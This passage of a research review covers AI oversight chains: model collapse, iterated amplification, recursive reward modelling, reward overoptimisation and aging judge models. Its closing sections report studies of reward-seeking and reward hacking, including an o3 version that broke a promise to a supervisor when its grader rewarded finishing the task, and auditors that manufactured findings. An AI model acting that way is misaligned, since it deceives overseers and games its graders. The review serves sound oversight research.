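Here ε is the distance between the best available model and the real data, L measures how quickly the curvature of the training objective varies between data points, and α is the objective's minimum curvature at the best model. If the best model is perfect, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2, so more than two-thirds of the data must be real. A worse model needs a larger share of real data. The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary, and the paper's own experiment suggests that it isn't. After 20 rounds of training on equal amounts of real and synthetic faces, an image generator still produced pictures similar in quality to those from a generator trained only on real faces.

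Seddik and colleagues derived a much stricter limit. Their bound guarantees that a model with a large vocabulary stays close to the first generation only if the amount of synthetic data grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of real data. Again, exceeding the limit removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause collapse. Another formula in the same paper shows that the model keeps nearly all its variety even when synthetic data far outnumber the real data, if the original dataset is large.

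Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, proved a bound for a constant share α of real data (a different α from the one above). In this bound, the drift accumulated over i rounds is proportional to (1 − (1 − α)^i)/α. The error in the simple loop grows in the same way, towards the limit δ/h. The theorem also requires "recursive stability", meaning that changing one item in the original data must not greatly change what the model produces many rounds later.

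He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, studied chains that receive new real data in each round but discard the old. They asked how much weight the real data should have in training. If k is the ratio of real to synthetic items, the best constant weight for estimating an average is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the real data should get 61.8% of the weight. If only 10% of the data is real, it should get 28%, and the long-run error is then 28% of the error from using the newest real data alone. Mixing the same data without extra weight raises that figure to 53%. At the invented link from B to C, where people made 0.5% of the comparisons, the formula would give human comparisons 6.8% of the weight, which means counting each about 15 times. This assumes that all errors are random. If B also had a systematic fault, the human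 comparisons should get more weight.

The minimum weight for avoiding collapse is far lower. With 1,000 synthetic items per round, He and colleagues found that the error in the estimated spread of the data stays finite if real data get more than about 0.1% of the weight. A finite error can still be very large.

| Analysis | Real data in each round | Sufficient condition | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
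| Bertrand and colleagues | The original set | Real share above two-thirds, or more | Return to the best available model from nearby |
| Seddik and colleagues | The original set | Very little synthetic data | Closeness to the first model |
| Fu and colleagues | The original set | A constant share and a stable model | Limited accumulated drift |
| He and colleagues | A new set; old ones discarded | A small minimum weight | Finite error |
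| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | The original set among all later data | Keeping all data | Limited random error in linear regression |

### Why the answers disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Accumulating data keeps error bounded, but the model can still do worse than one trained only on natural data. After ten rounds of regression with accumulation, the error is about 1.5c, where c is the error from one batch of real data. Ten batches of real data would give an error of about 0.1c.

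*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as its dataset grows. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which models remained stable with far more synthetic data, because a model that stops improving hasn't necessarily become worse.

If all the synthetic data derive from one real dataset, they can't contain more information about the world than that dataset did, as He and colleagues point out. Keeping the original dataset can preserve what the first model had to learn from, but only new real data can fill the gaps in it. If the amount of new real data stays constant each round while the amount of synthetic data grows, the new data's share shrinks, unless the developer gives it more weight.

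Keeping all the original data doesn't always preserve the information in it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of models in which the first model is almost perfect but the second can collapse, even though it trains on all the original data plus an equal amount of synthetic data. These counterexamples are specially built, but they show that any general guarantee against collapse must include some condition on the model.

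Recent work hasn't settled on a percentage. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an image-generation method remained stable throughout when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. These results are discouraging for a developer who hopes to manage with 1%, but neither paper shows that 90% is necessary.

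### Filtering by an outside verifier

A chain can also receive new information from a verifier that accepts, rejects or corrects synthetic data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes closed loops, whose only outside information is the original dataset, from loops that also receive fresh data or a verifier's decisions. Earlier studies had prevented degradation with this additional information, but in closed loops they had only made it level off, at a quality no better than the first model's.

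The verifier can be a person, a trained model or a program built on expert knowledge, and *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) considers corrections from all three. A program that encodes the laws of physics can correct an impossible body movement as often as necessary, with almost no human effort. But few of the judgments in an oversight chain have a standard as fixed as the laws of physics.

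KITE, the method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), is closer to an oversight chain. In each round, it generates many possible training questions and selects a small batch that targets the current model's weaknesses. A strong labeller answers the selected questions, and the answers are added to all the earlier verified data. The developer then starts again from the same base model and fine-tunes it on the combined data, so a fault in the previous model's weights can't pass directly to the next.

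A strong labeller is hard to find. If the labeller is a model, its errors enter every round, and Yi and colleagues' result on verifiers suggests that the chain will converge to the labeller's judgments. Filtering can then keep the chain stable without any human labels, but around the wrong target.

### From data to judgments

Old text remains a valid example of human writing no matter how many models are trained after it. Because the target in these experiments is fixed, a stored dataset can keep a chain of models from drifting. In an oversight chain, stored human judgments cover less and less of what newer models do, so the success of accumulation probably makes stored judgments look more useful than they are. Alemohammad and colleagues' fresh-data loop is a better analogy for oversight, though even its new images came from the same source as the old ones.

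The early loss of rare cases seems more likely to carry over to judgments. If five comparisons in 10,000 involve a program that quietly turns off a security check, a successor that learns from its predecessor's verdicts could lose the ability to judge those cases before it lost more common distinctions, while its average agreement with people hardly changed. If Suresh and colleagues' result applied to judgments, a distinction that appeared ten times as often would last about ten times as many rounds.

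Preserving the human data perfectly wouldn't guarantee that a model stays on intent, because it would preserve the labellers' biases too. Developers also often want a model to depart from its human data, for instance by writing fewer insults than people do. If drift is measured as distance from the original data, that improvement counts as drift.

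## Iterated amplification: human judgment on small subquestions

In iterated amplification, people decide how to split questions and combine the subanswers rather than label finished answers. If a few ways of splitting work for many questions, a small number of human decisions could guide the training of a very capable model.

### How the training works

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, defines it in one line:

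A[n + 1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the person and A[n] is the current model. "Amplify" combines the two, and "Distil" trains the next model on their joint answers. Each pass through both steps is one link in an oversight chain.

The version that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018 runs four processes at the same time:

1. The person takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model, and then writes an answer. The software records every decision.
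2. A second model, the human predictor, learns from these records to choose subquestions and write answers as the person would.
3. The predictor takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the current model's help.
4. The current model trains on those questions and answers.

At first, the model answers at random and is no help, but the person can answer the easiest questions alone. The model learns those answers through the predictor and can then help with slightly harder questions, and so on.

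The predictor reduces human work because it can answer any number of training questions once it has learned how the person splits questions and combines answers. People's decisions make up all of the predictor's training examples and none of the main model's, so the human share depends on which model the developer counts.

### A small decomposition tree

One of the 2018 test tasks uses a list that sends each number to another number. Here is a version with eight numbers:

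1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

The question is where a counter that starts at 1 will be after 13 moves. The rule for splitting is to make half the moves, make the same number again from the new position, and add a single move if the total is odd.

- 13 moves from 1 lead to 5
  - 6 moves from 1 lead to 3
    - 3 moves from 1 lead to 2
    - 3 moves from 2 lead to 3
  - 6 moves from 3 lead to 8
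    - 3 moves from 3 lead to 4
    - 3 moves from 4 lead to 8
  - 1 move from 8 leads to 5

The full tree has seven splits and 13 single moves. In training, the expert makes only the top split, and the current model answers both six-move questions directly. The expert looks up single moves in the list, so those answers are always correct. The same rule works for 63 moves or for a different list, so the predictor can learn it from few examples.

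### What the 2018 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that split each question by a fixed rule. The table shows how many times they called the program.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the scripted expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that is defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does a number end up after up to 63 moves? | 7,000 |
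| Wildcard search | What do the values of all inputs that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group of connected points that contains this one? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of questions with correct answers to learn the same tasks. Even 24,000 is less than 0.25% of ten million. Amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question, but it reached similar results without using the correct answers to the full questions.

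The experiments show that a model can learn how to split a problem from far fewer examples than it needs to learn the answers. They don't show how many decisions people would have to make. The program never made a mistake, its lookups were always correct, and it rejected subanswers that contradicted each other, so the human bias b in the simple loop was zero. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split real tasks, and they expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

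Real tasks also involve values. Their example is comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of the model could estimate the costs and the number of passengers, but someone still has to decide how much a lower fare is worth compared with a shorter wait. People may disagree about that, and no fixed rule settles it.

### Independent and shared errors

A wrong subanswer usually makes the final answer wrong, so errors can grow as questions get harder. Suppose distillation adds 0.1 percentage points of error at each level, and every longer question depends on two shorter ones. The error is then 0.1% for questions with three moves, 0.3% for seven and 3.1% for 63, so it about doubles with each level. In the 2018 experiments, the model could keep reducing these errors with more training, because the splits and lookups it learned from were correct.

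Redundancy is another way to reduce errors. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes splitting the defence of a computer network into smaller and smaller tasks, down to whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten such lines, and a copy of the model has a 1% chance of misjudging each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 9.6%. A majority vote among three copies on every line reduces that chance to 0.3%.

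Now suppose half of these errors are shared, because every copy has wrongly learned that a certain kind of login is harmless. Voting removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so it can't reduce the risk below about 5%, however many copies vote. Someone other than the copies, who knows the login is dangerous, has to correct the shared error.

A much larger test found both kinds of error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose a single move, and the system kept asking until one move was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct move gets k votes ahead first with a probability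 of

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of 0.1% per vote, a run without voting would contain about 1,000 mistakes. With k = 3, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1%, and the actual run had none.

If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. An earlier test on 10,000 moves had found no move that the model got wrong twice, so that sample was too small to reveal the problem.

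The run needed no human labels, but the prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, and every move had exactly one correct answer.

### Reliability amplification and hidden errors

Voting is harder when several answers are acceptable. Christiano proposed reliability amplification for this situation. *Universality and security amplification* defines it as combining several agents that usually behave well into a group that does so more reliably. In one version, three copies of a model discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and all three vote on which proposals they approve. If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least two are bad is 0.03%. When one is bad, the two good copies have to recognise good proposals more often than chance. They may be unable to do this if the bad copy is much more capable.

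The scheme would alternate this step with ordinary amplification, which makes errors more likely. Suppose amplification multiplies the chance of a bad result by ten, and the vote fails only when at least two of the three copies are bad. A model that starts with a 0.1% chance of a bad result then improves to 0.03% after one round of both steps and to 0.003% after two. A model that starts at 1% gets worse, reaching 2.8% and then 19%. Under these assumptions, the process improves only models that start below about a third of a percent, so people would have to make the first model quite reliable.

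The main objection to voting is that it removes only the errors that other copies can recognise. If all the copies share a fault that people can't see, it survives the vote, and distillation passes it on to the next model. Thousands of copies then apply it to different subquestions, and they may agree perfectly while all drifting from intent. Voting can even increase errors. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

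The human predictor may be one source of such a fault. It learns what the person decided but not the memories and background knowledge behind the decision, so it may learn a reason that fits the recorded cases but fails on new ones.

Christiano treated questions on which most copies fail as a separate problem, called security amplification. The idea is to show each copy a piece of the input too small to mislead it. *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed, and listed errors that amplification magnifies among the possible reasons. According to one of the winning criticisms, an input could still mislead the system as a whole, even if it could not mislead any single copy. A harmful input might also be harder to recognise in small pieces. I expect this trade-off to matter in practice, because a person who sees only one piece has the same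 difficulty.

### Experiments with people

Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can solve a complex problem by splitting it into small tasks, each of which makes sense without the rest. The early experiments involved only people, but OpenAI later used people's judgments of smaller pieces when it trained models to summarise books.

In late 2018, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns working on mathematical programming problems. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that the programmers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem started, while one programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The comparison is rough because the programmers were new to this way of working and some problems received much less time than others.

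One problem passed through 41 players, and none of them fixed a mistake in a single line of code. Each had ten minutes, which wasn't enough to understand the program and find the mistake. One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Adding players therefore helped little unless someone had already split the problem well.

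Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. Experts read film reviews and made claims about them, some true and some false. They supported the claims with subclaims and short quotations, and other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw only one step of an argument, whereas the judge in a debate, another way to divide a question, usually sees the whole exchange.

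Judges who saw only the main claim were right 55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65% when they also saw supporting quotations, and to 69% when they saw subclaims as well. These figures are probably too high, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, and other rules gave 55% or 59% for the arguments with subclaims. The version with 69% accuracy accepted one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones.

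Some errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations described the characters as "kids" and "brats". It was clear from the full review that they were immature adults, but the evidence was spread too widely to fit into a short rebuttal. In many other cases, the judges didn't notice that an argument lacked a necessary piece of evidence.

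The experiment also took a lot of human work. The 49 arguments with subclaims required 1,552 judgments, or about 32 for each claim about a short review. Splitting a task makes each judgment smaller but can greatly increase their number. The human work falls only when models make most of the judgments, and then it matters whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Where language models lose context

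Recent tests have measured how much information language models lose between steps. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, gave mathematics problems to 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each model worked in several stages. After the first stage, the model received only the previous stage's output in one condition, and the original problem as well in the other.

Google's Gemma 3 12B lost the most. It solved 15% of the problems when later stages weren't given the original problem and 55.5% when they were, compared with 79.5% in a single call. Adding meaningless text of similar length didn't help, so the loss came from the missing information. The newer Gemma 4 12B still lost 37 points.

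In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B lost 36.5 points when one stage had to list the quantities in the problem. The loss fell to 7 points when the instruction also asked for the relationships between the quantities. Showing the original problem to only one later stage helped most when that stage came just after the information had been lost. The test used chains of steps rather than trees, and larger models may lose less, but the results suggest that whoever combines the subanswers should have the original question and enough of its context.

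Losses also build up when agents report to other agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed records of AI research agents and found that when a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn only 57% of the time. In separate records of agents working together, about one instruction in sixteen led to work that missed the instruction's purpose. Combining these figures, the paper estimates that two tiers of agents keep 54% of the findings a single agent would, and three tiers keep 29%. This estimate probably overstates the harm, because an agent may be right to ignore an irrelevant search result.

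Extra tiers protect the agent at the top from some errors. If ten agents each summarise ten findings, the top agent reads ten summaries instead of 100 findings, so fewer mistakes can enter its memory. A person in that position would also save time, but couldn't tell from the summaries what the agents had left out.

A bad split can lead to a wrong answer even when every subanswer is correct. In an example from *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a small model had to find an earl's paternal grandmother. It asked for the earl's mother instead of his father. The search agent correctly named the mother, the model asked about her parents, and the final answer was the wrong woman. People who checked only the subanswers would have found nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, they would have needed to check the split, which is the part of the work that the human predictor takes over.

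### Human feedback after deployment

Even a good predictor may encounter situations that its training didn't cover. Wei Dai, a longstanding critic of the proposal, raised this problem with Christiano in a discussion of *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*. Dai argued that gaps in what the model has learned from people can cause failures at any time after deployment, and that closing them takes more human feedback. But AI systems may work much faster than people can respond. The developer would then have to slow the system down and fall behind competitors, or let it continue without enough feedback to keep it safe.

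Suppose a system handles a million questions a day, and one in 10,000 has to be split into subquestions in a way that people have never judged. People then have to judge 100 cases a day. If the system handles a hundred times as many questions and the share of new cases stays the same, people have to judge 10,000 a day.

Christiano agreed that the problem exists and pointed out that it affects every machine-learning system. A system that doesn't need to follow human intent has an advantage because it can learn directly from the world without waiting for people. Christiano hoped to avoid the delay either by breaking questions down until people only had to answer very simple ones, which would stay the same in new situations, or by removing people from the process altogether. Assuming iterated amplification works at all, Christiano thought it more likely than not that one or the other could be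 achieved. If neither was possible, developers could train on a wider range of situations and give people more abstract tasks, but Christiano didn't know of a formal guarantee for that case.

The counting task fits Christiano's hope exactly. Its splitting rule works for every list and every number of moves, so a human's earlier decision about how to split remains valid. Ought's film reviews fit much less well, since many steps still required judges to weigh fine points of meaning even after two levels of splitting. For tasks like the reviews, a developer would need people available after deployment, and the number would depend on how often the system encountered a kind of question it couldn't split reliably.

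## Recursive reward modelling and reward models that go out of date

In recursive reward modelling, people judge finished work with help from models trained earlier in the chain. Leike and colleagues class the scheme as a form of iterated amplification that replaces the original version's imitation with a reward model. It can fail if the help is poor, or if the reward model learned from judgments of one model's work and is now scoring a model that works differently.

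### Assistants for the evaluator

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers. People take a long time to check such papers, so the developer first trains an assistant on the easier job of reviewing papers for badly run experiments and unclear writing. People then rate each paper after reading it alongside the assistant's review, and the developer uses the ratings to train a reward model for the research agent. That agent could later help people evaluate something harder, such as the plan for a whole laboratory.

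People give the verdict at every link, but more and more of their evidence comes from models. Suppose a careful review takes ten hours unaided and one hour with assistance. Assistance then raises the number of verdicts from 1,000 hours of human work from 100 to 1,000. The human share of the verdicts is 100% in both cases, even if the assisted reviewers never open the data files, so h can stay high while people examine less and less of the work themselves.

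The scheme rests on the assumption that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network once, which can take a very long time even though anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. They note that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where the answer is all there is to inspect, but that it holds again if the model also has to explain its answer.

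Assistants can help people judge questions that are too hard to settle alone. For example, a person can't work out alone whether there is a bridge design that survives every possible objection, because there are too many objections. If one assistant proposes a design and another picks the most serious objection, the person only has to decide whether that design survives that objection. Each further assistant can let the person judge a question with one more "there is" or "for every" in it. However, the verdict depends on the quality of the objection, so if the assistant misses a fatal one, the person approves an unsafe design.

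A gap in the evaluation has the same effect. If nobody checks whether a paper's data are real, the research agent is free to invent them. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model list the aspects to check and another look for omissions, which only helps if the second model notices what the first left out.

### Early tests with books, summaries and code

OpenAI tested parts of the scheme between 2021 and 2024. The models are now old, but the tests remain useful because people did the judging.

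Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries of pieces they could read quickly, so they could produce training labels without reading a whole book. To test the result, people read 40 recent books in full and rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the model's summaries scored six, the typical score for human summaries, and about 15% scored five. Many of the others read like lists of events. Training on judgments of the pieces taught the model to write sensible summaries of whole books, but usually not good ones.

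*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model trained on human-written critiques could help people find flaws in summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without help. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also seemed to recognise flaws that they didn't mention, so an evaluator who relies on such a model can miss flaws that it could have pointed out.

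In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues moved from summaries to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers then trained a critic model, CriticGPT, on human comparisons of critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

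### Invented faults and critiques of critiques

False alarms become a larger problem as the work improves. Suppose a critic finds 80% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty, the critic flags 40 of them and about 95 sound ones. A person then checks 135 answers instead of 1,000, but ten faults go unseen. If a better model gives only five faulty answers in 1,000, the critic flags four of them and about 100 sound ones. The person still checks about 104 answers, and 96% of the alarms are false. An evaluator who has dismissed two dozen false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next real one.

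Another model could check the critic. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They reported encouraging results from tests with people checking people, people checking models, and models checking models. If the pattern holds, a person who can't follow a proof might still be able to judge an argument about one objection to it. A second critic can expose an invented fault, because the first critic has to point to something in the work, but extra rounds of critique don't help the person judge a fault that no critic mentions.

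Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into the problem of invented faults in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained models to investigate other models. They planted hidden behaviours in the target models and first rewarded an auditor either for alarming results or for identifying what they had planted. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they hadn't established. It helped to have a judge compare two investigations of the same target instead of scoring each separately, and to use targets with nothing planted in them for half of the training. With these changes, an auditor based on Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Opus 4.6.

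With planted faults, this kind of training needs little human labour, because the developer already knows the right answer. McAleese and colleagues' inserted bugs have the same advantage, but in both cases the critic practises on faults that somebody thought of.

### Why a fixed reward model fails

As training changes a model, fewer of its answers resemble the ones that people compared. Training also pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

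Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then trained language models to score well on a proxy. They could then compare the proxy's score with the gold score, which nobody can do when the gold standard is human intent.

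They measured how far a model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. To calculate it, one takes answers from the trained model, finds how much more probable each has become, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. A KL of zero means no change. Picking the best of 100 answers from the original model gives a KL of about 3.6. With d as the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score from reinforcement learning followed the curve

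R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

The coefficient α reflects how much true improvement each unit of distance brings, and β reflects how quickly overoptimisation eats into it. Both depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives these gains:

| Distance, d | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.5 |

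The model improves until its KL reaches 7.4, then gets worse, and by a KL of 55 it is no better than before training. For any positive α and β, the peak comes at 37% of the distance at which the gain disappears, or about 14% of the KL at that point. The proxy's score can keep rising after the peak, so a developer who watches only that score would train past it.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. So, at least in that experiment, the 2,000 human comparisons at the invented link from B to C would barely have been enough on their own to train a reward model.

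### Fresh preferences in every round

The obvious remedy is to collect new preferences on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Developers call this iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues estimated its effect by dividing the distance d into k equal steps, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

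In the invented example, covering a distance of 10 in a single step gives −1.5 points. Splitting it into two steps gives 2.0, three gives 4.0 and four gives 5.4. Each extra round of human labels adds less than the one before, with 3.5 points from the second round, 2.0 from the third and 1.4 from the fourth. The new labels also don't correct errors already reflected in α, such as noise in the reward model present from the first step.

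Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this process for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. In each round, this model compared pairs of answers that the latest language model gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model (70 million parameters in the main experiments) on these comparisons, then used its scores as the reward for training a 410-million-parameter language model.

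They trained the reward model on comparisons from the latest round only, from all rounds pooled, or from a sample of all rounds that was the same size as a single round. Pooling worked best, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive under all three methods.

The benefit of fresh comparisons is clearest in the runs that used only the latest ones. Their reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons in round four, just as in round one, but the trained model did much better because the comparisons now covered the kinds of answers that training leads to. Wolf and colleagues had only four runs of this version, compared with eight of most others. Pooling also gave the reward model more comparisons, 4,000 by the last round. The fixed-size sample drew on the same four rounds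 and did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so much of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more comparisons.

Gains faded after three rounds for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after four with every method the researchers tried. The simulated people supplied every label, so h was 100% throughout, and a shortage of human judgments relative to machine judgments can't explain the remaining error. The reward model was still a small model's approximation, and training kept leading to outputs that it scored wrongly.

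Fresh labels also repaired the reward model more easily than they repaired the model being trained. The most reliable approach was to return to the same early language model in every round and retrain it with the improved reward model. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite new comparisons in each. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and finishing points produced steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. A developer who builds each successor in an oversight chain from its predecessor's weights takes the same risk.

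Old preferences can help keep a reward model up to date if the developer picks them well. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, started from about 75,000 stored comparisons. Before each of two training rounds, they picked 2,000 whose answers resembled what the current model was writing and updated the reward model on those. They tried four ways of choosing. After the second round, two of the resulting models won 55% of comparisons against a model whose reward model had learned from all 75,000, and the other two won 41%. The evidence is thin because the model was a small version of GPT-2 and another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the winners. The method also fails if a new model starts hiding errors in a way that no earlier model did, because no stored comparison will show that behavior.

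### Judges that age

Judge models that pick the better of two answers can also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well such judges assess answers from models newer than the ones whose answers they were trained on.

The researchers divided nine models into two groups. The older, weaker ones solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems at the first attempt, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test case paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. The correct solutions were known, so no human labels were needed. They trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three methods.

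All nine combinations were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The loss at a single step is modest but systematic, and systematic errors accumulate in the simple loop. The experiment can't separate the effect of age from that of skill, since the newer models were also stronger, but the two would usually change together in an oversight chain.

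Updating a judge didn't make it much worse at judging older answers. Judges trained only on the newer answers scored at most 3.3 points lower on the older ones than judges trained for those, and some scored higher. The researchers also took judges trained on the older answers and trained them further on the newer ones, using one of the three methods. For two of the three judges, this worked about as well on the newer answers as starting again with only new data. A developer might therefore be able to update a judge at each link without rebuilding it, if someone supplies correct verdicts on the new answers.

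Judges were also usually less accurate on problems they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same models. Fresh verdicts on familiar problems wouldn't fix this. A successor that can take on new kinds of work needs fresh judgments of that work too, and mathematics problems with known solutions are about the easiest to judge.

### Models that aim at the grader

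The trained models discussed so far could exploit errors in their reward models without having any concept of a reward model. A more capable model can work out that something is grading it and reason about what the grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, even with no concept of reward. If a programming model decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward but still doing what its designers wanted.

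The second case is hard to detect, since the model's behaviour is correct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test for it:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
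3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used each style.

If the copies write in different styles and each follows its own grader, the model gives the grader's preferences more weight than the users'. The documents had to give the grader and the users opposite preferences, because otherwise a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler than using documents, but models often recognised that as a test and chose the answer they thought would look best.

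Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions more strongly favoured the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the preference between them changed much less.

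Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to finish its task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having opposite preferences. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
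| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version was more honest than the early one. A developer who tested both versions with those documents would have concluded that training had made the model more honest, when much of the improvement depended on what the model expected its grader to reward.

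Højmark and colleagues explain why the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson may not work here. That remedy is more varied training, with cases in which the wrong lesson leads to a bad score. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets a high score in every new case, just as a model with the intended aim does, so training does not favour either one. If the grader makes mistakes, training favours the model that follows the mistakes.

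More variety may even make matters worse. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 training episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that only works there can be rewarded in all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit can be rewarded in at most ten, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can still be rewarded in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test arguments like this one.

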